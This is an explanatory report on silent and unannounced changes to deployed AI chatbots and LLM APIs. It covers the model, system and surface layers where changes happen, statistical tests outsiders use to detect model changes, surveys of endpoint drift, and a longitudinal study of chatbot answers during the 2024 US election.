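# Changing AI models during elections, crises and clinical use: freezing, logging and announcing updates

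## What counts as a model update, and what makes a period sensitive?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce answers from huge amounts of text. People use these models over the internet, so a developer can change a chatbot for all its users at once, at any time. Most changes aim to improve the product, but they also mean that the chatbot a voter consults in October may behave differently from the one researchers tested in August. The same is true for a doctor using an AI tool or someone looking for news in an emergency. This raises the question of whether developers should hold changes back at such times, or at least record and announce them.

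*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use AI chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

An update need not involve a new model, because much of what shapes an answer is outside the model, in its instructions, filters, search tools and routing. Engineers call the model and these other parts together the deployed system.

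### One question on its way through a deployed system

Suppose a voter typed "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?" in October 2026. The correct answer was yes, if the voter met the deadlines. Any qualified voter may request a mail ballot between 93 and 11 days before an election and must return it by 7 p.m. on Election Day, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Early Voting Procedures*. The last day to request one for the November 3 general election was October 23, according to the calendar in the Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *November 3, 2026 Arizona General Election*. On October 22, a good answer was "yes, but request your ballot by tomorrow". On October 24, a voter with no mail ballot on the way had to vote in person.

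**Routing.** The question may first pass through a router, a program that picks which of several models will answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a group of models behind a router, Fortune (2025) reported. A month later, the company began testing another rule, which moved sensitive or emotional messages to a different model mid-chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users who did not ask got no notice, according to The Decoder. A developer could adjust such a rule to send the Arizona question to a smaller model while the name on the screen stayed the same.

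A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives before the voter's words. Anthropic explains in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it uses its system prompt to include instructions on political neutrality in every Claude.ai conversation. Adding one sentence, perhaps telling the model to refer all voting questions to state officials, could change a full answer into a link without retraining the model. Metaxa and Engler say the industry discloses these edits inconsistently.

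**The model.** A model consists of weights, the numbers set during training. A developer can train it further and release the result under the old name. OpenAI revised GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without renaming it, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and did the same with another model in August. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday conversation. OpenAI used this version only in ordinary chat and kept the earlier one in its Work and Codex products, so the same name then referred to two models.

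**Web search.** Election rules keep changing after a model's training ends, so many chatbots search the web before they answer. Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 600 prompts about the US midterms and found that they searched 92% and 95% of the time. Otherwise, they relied on their training. Developers can change how readily a model searches and which sources it favors, and they can add new sources. On October 20, 2026, three days before Arizona's deadline for requesting a mail ballot, OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to announce that ChatGPT now drew on voting data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles deadlines and polling places with election officials. Google had announced a similar connection in September (Richardson, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

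A **safety classifier** is a separate program that can screen the question or the answer and block or alter it. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for signs of prohibited uses, including spreading misleading information about voting. If a developer made such a filter stricter, an innocent question about mail ballots might get a stock refusal. Filters also differ by seller. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure cloud service applies one by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, while OpenAI's own programming interface does not.

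Voters see only the output of an AI system, so they cannot tell which part of it has changed. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives an example. The organization's researchers were testing Google's AI search summaries with common voter questions, including how to vote by mail in Arizona, when the format changed around February 2, 2026. Answers that had averaged 224.5 words often shrank to a nine-word line above a list of links, while spot checks on other topics still produced written summaries. A new routing rule, a filter or a change in the page layout could have caused this. The researchers asked Google's AI for the reason, but its answer is weak evidence because a model is not a reliable source on its developer's decisions.

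### Model, system and surface changes

Abraham and Bucknall, researchers at Pivotal Research and the University of Oxford, sort changes made after release into three layers.

- *Model-layer changes* alter the weights. A developer may train the model further, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing (quantization). The August revision of GPT-5.6 Sol belongs here.
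- *System-layer changes* leave the weights alone and alter what surrounds them: system prompts, classifiers, search and data sources, access to tools, routing rules, the amount of computing spent on each answer, or the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces for the model. OpenAI's connection to Democracy Works is one.
- *Surface-layer changes* concern where and when a user meets the system. Abraham and Bucknall include differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other firms' software uses the model, and also the replacement of one model by another during a session. ChatGPT's switch to a different model in an emotional conversation is of this kind.

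Some changes fall into more than one layer. A routing rule belongs to the system layer, but its visible effect, a new model halfway through a chat, counts as a surface change. The distinction still matters for anyone drafting a rule. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance frameworks focus mostly on the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. A ban on changing "the model" before an election would still allow changes to four of the five steps in the Arizona example.

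### When is a change silent?

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a lasting name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Programmers sometimes try to keep a model's behavior consistent by setting its "temperature" to zero or supplying a fixed seed. These settings reduce randomness in the choice of words, but they don't prevent the provider from changing the snapshot behind an alias.

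Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without corresponding public disclosure. When scoring companies' practices, they use a stricter test, which requires the disclosure to link the change to a named version and an effective date. The stricter test is more useful here because a researcher needs both details to work out which system gave an answer on October 22. OpenAI announced the August revision of GPT-5.6 Sol with a date, so it was not silent under the looser definition, but it is a borderline case under the stricter test because the old and new versions share a name.

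An undisclosed edit to a classifier counts as a silent update even if the model's weights don't change, but a different answer to the same question does not prove that there was an update.

Chance is one reason a chatbot's answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed, because language models pick their words partly at random. If a chatbot mentions Arizona's request deadline in 80% of its answers and is asked once in September and once in October, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that only one of the two answers will mention it. Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work suggests repeating a prompt fifteen to twenty-five times for a reliable result. Even that catches only large shifts, because with twenty repeats in each month, the share of answers that mention the deadline could differ by up to about 25 percentage points through chance alone.

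The answers of a chatbot with web search can also change when the web changes, with no action by its developer. In November 2026, Arizonans rejected Proposition 144, which would have required mail voters to show identification in the 2028 presidential election (Hupka, 2026, *Arizonans reject major changes to state's election procedures*). Such a chatbot should have answered a question about mail voting in 2028 one way before the vote and another way after it. Even an unchanged page can produce different answers, depending on which passage the search picks out. For example, the Arizona Secretary of State's page on early voting also carries a notice about a registration deadline in October 2020.

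Behavioral drift is the wider term for change over time in how a deployed system answers the same inputs, whatever the cause. The news from Arizona can cause drift without any silent update. Silent updates also happen without observed drift, when a developer changes something that no outside test covers. Personalization makes drift harder to identify, since many chatbots now store facts about their users, and two neighbors may get different answers on the same afternoon.

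### Elections, crises and clinical care

A period is sensitive when errors or shifts in a system's answers would do unusual or irreversible harm. Elections, public crises and clinical care all qualify, but their timing differs, which largely determines which precautions are possible.

An election has a known date, and a voter who misses a deadline because of a bad answer cannot fix the mistake after the polls close. Chatbots give such answers even without an update. In an October 2026 study of seven chatbots, 5.9% of answers about voting logistics contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. An update adds the risk that an answer that was right when somebody checked it later becomes wrong for everyone at once. A change in how a chatbot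 describes candidates could also do harm by nudging many voters the same way, even if no single answer is false. Metaxa and Engler cite experiments in which political messages written by language models persuaded people about as well as messages by ordinary human writers.

Even when an election's date is known, the start and end of the sensitive period are unclear. In Arizona, military and overseas voting began on September 19, registration closed on October 5 and early voting opened on October 7. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to GPT-6 that same day, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. This was nearly four weeks before election day on November 3, but Arizonans could already vote.

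Crises are unscheduled, and the facts can change while people are asking about them. If an evacuation route closes, an answer that was right before the closure becomes dangerous. A chatbot can also fail people by starting to refuse their questions. Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week. Its preliminary results suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 may have begun refusing substantially more prompts about Israel in August 2025, during attacks on Gaza. The following month, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, and the rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler do not claim to know the cause. If developers did make those changes, people lost answers when the subjects were most urgent, at times that a freeze scheduled in advance would not have covered.

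Clinical use has no end date, so freezing a model for the whole sensitive period would mean never updating it. But updates can also introduce errors that go unnoticed. Suppose a hospital checks in March that an AI tool includes every drug allergy in its summaries of patients' notes. In June an update makes the summaries shorter, and they occasionally omit an allergy. The staff have learned to trust the tool and have no reason to check again. OpenAI's August update was meant to give more focused answers with less extra detail, which suits a casual question about the weather but is less clearly desirable in a medication list. Delaying that update would have had a drawback too, because in the company's internal tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the new GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Medicine therefore needs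 a safe way to introduce changes. Abraham and Bucknall note that makers of medical devices, drugs and aircraft already follow formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

### Freezing, logging, announcing, pinning and testing

Public debate tends to conflate several precautions. A change freeze bars changes for a set period, except in defined emergencies. Logging means keeping a dated record of every change, whether or not the public can read it at the time. Announcing a change means telling users about it, usually in a public changelog, before or when it takes effect. Version pinning lets a customer stay on a chosen model snapshot until they decide to move. A regression test runs a fixed set of cases before and after a change to find what has become worse.

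A developer can freeze, log or announce updates without doing the other two. OpenAI announced the move to GPT-6 on the day Arizona's early voting opened, without freezing anything. Abraham and Bucknall propose a rule that would require developers to log and disclose any change to a system prompt, classifier, data source or routing rule within a fixed time, but would still let them make the change immediately. A hospital could pin a model snapshot while the developer kept revising the public chatbot every week. A company could also freeze its system for a month without telling anyone, but outsiders would then be unable to check that it had.

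A freeze needs a scope as well as dates. If OpenAI had frozen all of ChatGPT from October 1 until the polls closed, it would have had to delay GPT-6 and, unless the freeze included an exception, the Democracy Works data.

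## How often do deployed models change without notice?

Whether developers need to freeze, log or announce changes depends partly on how often deployed models change without notice. Developers' records are too incomplete to show how often this happens. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders, who ask a model the same questions at different times and compare the answers.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

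The best-known comparison dates from July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. They gave each version the same eight tasks and kept the randomness of its answers low. These are GPT-4's results in the revised paper:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
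|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (a digit puzzle) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive or dangerous questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several sources | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Short programming problems | Code ran as delivered and passed | 52.0% | 10.0% |
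| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | about 25% | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. Its score on the prime-number questions, for instance, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chance explains only a small part of such changes. On the opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

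Headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving or declining.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study showed a change in behavior, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of ability. A model gains its abilities in pretraining, which takes months, is expensive, and is something developers don't repeat for the same model. Its behavior comes from fine-tuning, which is cheaper further training that developers do regularly and that can bring out or suppress abilities.

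Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the prime-number test. The first version of the paper had asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions. The March version listed the factors to check, then gave an answer without checking them.

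They had a similar complaint about the code test. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that make code display neatly in a chat window, and the automatic grader rejected anything that wasn't pure code. Nobody had checked whether the programs themselves were correct.

The revised paper deals with both points. Once Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the fall from 52% to 10% became a rise from 52% to 70%, so the June version was better at programming. For the primes, they switched to an even mix of primes and composites, which produced the figures in the table. A model would get the June version's 51.1% by answering "composite" almost every time.

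The March version's 84% is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it only guessed. The two studies probably differ because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have such a factor. A model can easily classify 16,450 as composite, for example. The March version seems to have handled these easy cases, while the June version seems to have answered without working through them. When asked to think step by step, the June version gave answers that averaged four characters, down from 638.

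Despite the criticism, behavior did change enough to break things, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. A company that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have seen failures in June, however good the code was. The medical exam result is more worrying for anyone who checks a tool by its average score. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes but made more new ones.

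Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so API customers could tell them apart. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) wrongly write in *Test Before You Deploy* that the fall in executable code came "without any version change". Chen and colleagues' figures show how far behavior can move in three months under one brand name, but not how often that happens unannounced.

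*ChatLog* (Tu et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT on the same benchmarks each month. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07 in March to 48.20 in April. The notable changes across the study occurred between March and April and between June and July, a pattern that looks more like the result of updates than random variation.

Kirgis and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) ran long conversations with GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those the benchmark's makers had published in August under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. The name was an alias, so OpenAI could have pointed it at a newer snapshot. Differences in how the two teams ran the test might also explain the reversal, but both teams also tested GPT-4o and it scored about the same each time, which makes a real change more likely.

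Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a test for drift should give the same result when repeated on an unchanged model, and that its developers should report the smallest change it can detect. Kaplan finds that none of the earlier studies of drift in deployed models reports the smallest detectable change, and that Chen and colleagues' repeat runs come closest to a check of repeatability.

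### How an outsider detects a change

The two-sample test is a standard statistical tool for detecting unannounced model changes. It checks whether two batches of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts, put each to the model several times, and store the answers.
2. Later, put the same prompts again with the same settings.
3. Compute a single number for how far apart the old and new batches are.
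4. Pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random batches and compute the number again. Repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

If only three shuffles in a thousand do so, chance is a poor explanation and the model has probably changed. The methods below differ mainly in what they compare at the third step, and that choice greatly affects what they cost.

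**Comparing whole answers.** Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take ten answers to each of 25 prompts and measure how similar any two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a model produces at each step). Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

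Suppose two old answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new answer also agree at 12, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0, and nothing has changed. If they agree at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, and the shuffling shows whether 6 is unusual.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had quantized or watermarked themselves. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the alterations. An audit cost less than a dollar. Cai and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, where the test detected quantization of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. They also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different hosting software, which would produce false accusations.

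In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to four of Meta's Llama models, which many companies can host because the weights are public. They checked 31 endpoints, each consisting of one model offered by one company. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimization that could alter the output. The study compared the endpoints with the released weights at a single point in time, so the undisclosed differences it found may not have come from updates.

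Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it might write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these values. To compare old and new values, they average the absolute differences in log probability across all the tokens that appear. If two tokens move from 50% and 30% to 45% and 35%, their log probabilities shift by 0.11 and 0.15, and the average is 0.13.

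The values vary even when nobody has changed the model. A host processes many customers' requests together, and small rounding errors depend on which requests share a batch and which chip handles them. The method therefore needs a statistical test and cannot treat every difference as a sign that the model has changed.

One token carries a lot of information about whether a model has changed, because most alterations affect all the model's weights and therefore its response to almost any prompt. The researchers built a benchmark of 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by a single step of further training. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly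 sampling would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the log probabilities that the cheaper method needs.

**Watching near-ties.** *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) gets around that restriction by using prompts called border inputs. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable token, but on a border input two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding errors decide between them, and the answer varies from one request to the next. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

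The researchers find border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to collect reference answers. Each later check collects three answers per prompt, fifteen in all. The researchers measure change with the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. If a prompt used to produce "The" and "A" equally often and now produces only "The", the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

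| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Year of hourly sampling | What the API must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 | Text |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 | Log probabilities |
| Border inputs | First token on five near-tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 | Text |

The last score comes from a later version of the benchmark with nine models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. On that version, a cheaper variant of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67 a year. Still, continuous monitoring by outsiders has become much cheaper. An earlier project that ran ordinary benchmarks on five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

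### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Because log-probability tracking is cheap, a 2025 survey could check 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Some endpoints were observed for only part of the survey, but the combined observation time was 42.8 years, which gives a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 14 months. Two of the changes were counted at both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint, so the number of separate events may be 35.

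The average rate differed widely between companies. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had nine suspected changes at 14 endpoints, a rate of 2.2 a year. OpenAI had none at 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that host such models. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure served a closed model, the rate was about 0.3 changes a year for closed models and 1.1 for open ones, so open models changed more often even after allowing for the mix. Published weights don't change, but the host chooses the numerical precision, the software and the chips, and it can put a different model behind the name. Inspecting the published weights doesn't reveal what a given host is running.

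The researchers asked four companies about changes they had noticed before July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These responses don't confirm that any particular alarm reflected a real change, but Nebius's answer makes it hard to dismiss all the alarms as noise.

### Why thousands of false alarms did not swamp the results

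A test with a 1% error rate is reliable enough for a single audit but not for hourly monitoring. Testing 189 endpoints every hour for 120 days takes 189 × 24 × 120 = 544,320 tests. Even if no model changed, a 1% error rate would produce about 5,400 false alarms, and the 37 real changes would be hard to find among that many. Over the combined 42.8 years that the endpoints were actually observed, there would be about 3,700 false alarms.

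A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but require many more shuffles of the answers. For 544,320 tests to produce only one false alarm on average, each test would need an error rate of about 0.0002%. Measuring a probability that small would take well over half a million shuffles per test, rather than a thousand.

The survey therefore used a different rule, comparing each endpoint's latest 24 samples with the previous 24 every hour. It reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. The standard-deviation condition adjusts for endpoints that are always noisy, and the 1.0 threshold excludes small shifts. An average difference of 1.0 in log probability means that the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely.

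The number of false alarms in the results is unknown. If the readings followed a bell curve, one at 12 standard deviations would practically never occur by chance. But real endpoints are less regular, and their readings may hold steady for days and then jump when heavy traffic sends requests to other machines. If nothing is assumed about the distribution of the noise, the 12-deviation condition guarantees only that fewer than one reading in 145 will exceed it, which still allows about 3,700 such readings in the worked example. The true number of false alarms is presumably far lower, given the second condition, but the researchers had no list of real changes to check against, so the changes they found should be cited as "suspected".

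Another approach is to check whether a change lasts. When a prompt is perfectly tied between two answers, three requests will all give the same answer one time in four by chance. All five prompts will do so together about once in 1,024 checks. The border-input team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, or 1,219 checks, so they could expect about one such coincidence even if every prompt were perfectly tied. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more, a pattern that chance would almost never produce.

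All such rules reduce false alarms at the risk of missing real changes. The survey's two conditions would miss a modest edit, and could miss a large one that a company introduced gradually over several weeks, because each day would look much like the day before. The border-input rule ignores anything that lasts less than four days. This is a serious gap for an election, because the rule would miss a fault that begins on a Saturday and ends on Tuesday night.

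### Newer monitoring results

The border-input team monitored 53 endpoints in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the 2025 survey. However, the sample was small, and the team chose cheap endpoints, whose hosts may have more reason to cut costs.

Together AI disclosed one of the eight changes in its public changelog, which recorded that on January 29 the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. The monitoring had detected a real change, but an attentive customer could have read about it. Counts of detected changes therefore overstate the number of silent ones unless somebody checks them against the changelogs.

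In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare the meaning of short answers every few hours, using 800 requests each time. They add up the evidence across checks and raise an alarm only when the total passes a threshold, which accounts for the repeated testing. In November 2025, they monitored several hosts of Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, showed no change, while nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra, set off an alarm. DeepInfra's requests were probably going to machines with different set-ups, so the endpoint never had one stable behavior, and the alarms are unlikely to mean that the model was updated every few hours.

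Some responses from OpenAI's API include a code identifying the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt repeatedly. Even dated snapshots, which customers choose for their stability, returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. One GPT-4o snapshot, from August 2024, returned 129, although log-probability tracking had detected no change in it between June and December 2025. The periods don't overlap, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that companies change their configurations constantly and that most of these changes have little effect on the answers. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

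Customers who buy access through a reseller may also get a different model from the one advertised. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) identify a model by its answers to obscure factual questions, including errors that it repeats reliably and other models don't share. An audit of even GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. They audited 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and found seven that were statistically inconsistent with the advertised model. The suspicion is that a middleman swapped in a cheaper model without the developer's involvement.

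### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that a model's answers have shifted but not why, which was also the difficulty with Google's shrinking search summaries. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, a database function it wrote passed all their tests one day, and the next day's version failed a test for safe encoding. They read this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but with three to five runs per prompt, it could just as well have been chance. Sometimes the cause is trivial. At one endpoint in the 2025 survey, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had adjusted the tokenizer.

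Intent is even harder to establish. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The monitor might have raised the same alarm if a host had quietly switched to cheaper chips. In 2023, many users believed that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied. Chen and colleagues' data could not show whether OpenAI had done so, and Zaharia confirmed that they were not making that accusation.

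An alarm also doesn't show that the change matters to anyone. A model's response to the letter "x" doesn't measure how it explains a mail-ballot deadline. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the statistical distance between endpoints and the difference in their scores on a programming test, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation.

Harmful changes can also go unnoticed, which is at least as important. Anthropic has described three changes that made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse in March and April 2026. One was an instruction in the system prompt to give shorter answers, which the company added on April 16 and removed four days later. Each change affected different users at different times. The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company's tests did not at first reproduce the problem. Since a developer with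 full access can miss such a problem for weeks, a lack of reports from outsiders is weak evidence that a model hasn't changed.

A monitor that tests a model in only one setting could also miss a change that affects users of another. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on subtly harmful medical advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked normal until 90% of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

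The largest gap is that nobody has published a comparable rate of change for consumer chatbots, the products that most people use. The endpoint surveys all worked through APIs, so they would not have detected a change to ChatGPT's own system prompt, router or search sources. OpenAI's clean record in the 2025 survey therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT changed. Measuring that would require questioning the chatbots themselves on the relevant subjects, as Metaxa and Engler do when they monitor refusals.

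## What changes in chatbots have been recorded during elections?

The fullest record of how AI answers changed during an election campaign comes from the 2024 US presidential race. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July 23, two days after Joe Biden left the race, to November 12, a week after the vote. The resulting dataset contains 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

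The researchers spent $33,482 on the project, and OpenAI and Google contributed another $11,300 in credits. Log-probability tracking can detect that an endpoint has changed for a few cents a year, but finding out what answers voters now get requires collecting full responses to many questions.

### Questions that should keep the same answer

Cen and colleagues wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They sorted the questions into two groups to distinguish changes in a model from changes in the world.

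- *Endogenous questions* (158) should get the same answer throughout the campaign. Examples are the date of the election and a candidate's voting record before 2024.
- *Exogenous questions* (415) may get new answers as the campaign goes on. They cover candidates' controversies, the issues that matter most to voters and the likely result in each state, among other things.

Only 45 of the endogenous questions were about the election. The other 113 were about the models' own policies and habits, and the researchers asked those weekly instead of daily. As a check, they also added 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If a company retrained a model, its answers to these questions might change along with its political ones, but they should stay the same if the company only tightened its election safeguards.

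Eight of the models had no web access and could not retrieve news, so even their exogenous answers should have changed only if something in the system did. Perplexity's model searched the web by itself. The other three were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro that the researchers had connected to Google Search.

### Measuring how far an answer has moved

Nobody can read 16 million answers, so Cen and colleagues had a small language model turn each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the cosine distance between two arrows u and u′ is

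1 − (u · u′) / (‖u‖ × ‖u′‖)

Here u · u′ means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖u‖ is the arrow's length. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. For each model and question, the researchers measured the distance from each day's answer to the average of that model's answers to that question over the whole study.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. A model's answer is embedded as (4, 3) for the first three quarters of the study and (3, 4) for the last quarter, so the average is (3.75, 3.25). The cosine distance from the average is 0.002 for the old answer and 0.023 for the new one. Plotted over time, the distance is flat before and after a single jump, which Cen and colleagues call a step change.

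This method can miss a change in the middle of the study. If the model had switched answers exactly halfway through, the average would be (3.5, 3.5), both answers would lie 0.010 from it, and the line would stay flat. The halfway point fell around September 17, so an update near that date might barely show on the charts.

The researchers also warn that the size of a distance has no useful meaning by itself. A chart can show when a shift happened, but someone has to read the answers to learn what changed.

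### The steps of September and October 2024

The charts for the models without web access have three visible steps, on September 3, September 24 and October 2.

Only the October step has a known cause. Between October 2 and 3, OpenAI switched the alias gpt-4o from the snapshot dated May 13 to the one dated August 6. The step appears only in GPT-4o's charts, as expected. Anyone whose software used the alias got a different model about five weeks before election day.

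On September 3, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed, mostly on questions about predictions and exit polls and hardly at all on questions about the election process. One question was what share of the vote Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would get among men and women. Before that date, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict and added that "Kamala Harris is not currently the Democratic nominee". Afterwards, a typical answer began with "I apologize" and added that "it's not confirmed that Harris and Trump will be the nominees".

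Both answers miss that Harris had been the nominee since August 5, and this shared mistake matters more than the difference between them. The model had no access to that information, and whatever happened on September 3 did not fix this.

Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that developers may sometimes adjust safeguards in response to campaign events such as debates, but Harris and Trump did not debate until September 10. It is also hard to attribute the change to an update by Anthropic, because the researchers used a fixed snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. Something around the weights could still have changed. But because models from two rival companies shifted on the same day, the way the researchers sent their questions may also have been the cause. The study's Perplexity model also changed versions on September 3, so at least one part of the set-up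 was different from that day on. However, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not shift, which is evidence against this explanation.

The September 24 step is clearest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only on the exogenous questions. When asked on September 23 to predict an exit poll about Harris, the model said its figures reflected "a net unfavorable rating". A day later, it said they reflected "the challenges she faces in public perception". When asked about voting by income, the model had only declined to predict, but on September 25 it added that "lower income voters may lean more Democratic". The cause of this step is also unknown.

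The changes were mild, and few voters would have noticed them. They count as shifts because similar small differences appeared across many questions and lasted.

Other changes in the charts are harder to interpret. Answers varied from day to day even with the temperature at zero and no web access, most of all for Gemini 1.0 Pro. One apparent sudden change, in the web-connected GPT-4o around October 11, probably resulted from the study's method. The researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens to save money, and around that date more of the model's answers were cut off before reaching the point, which made them look different.

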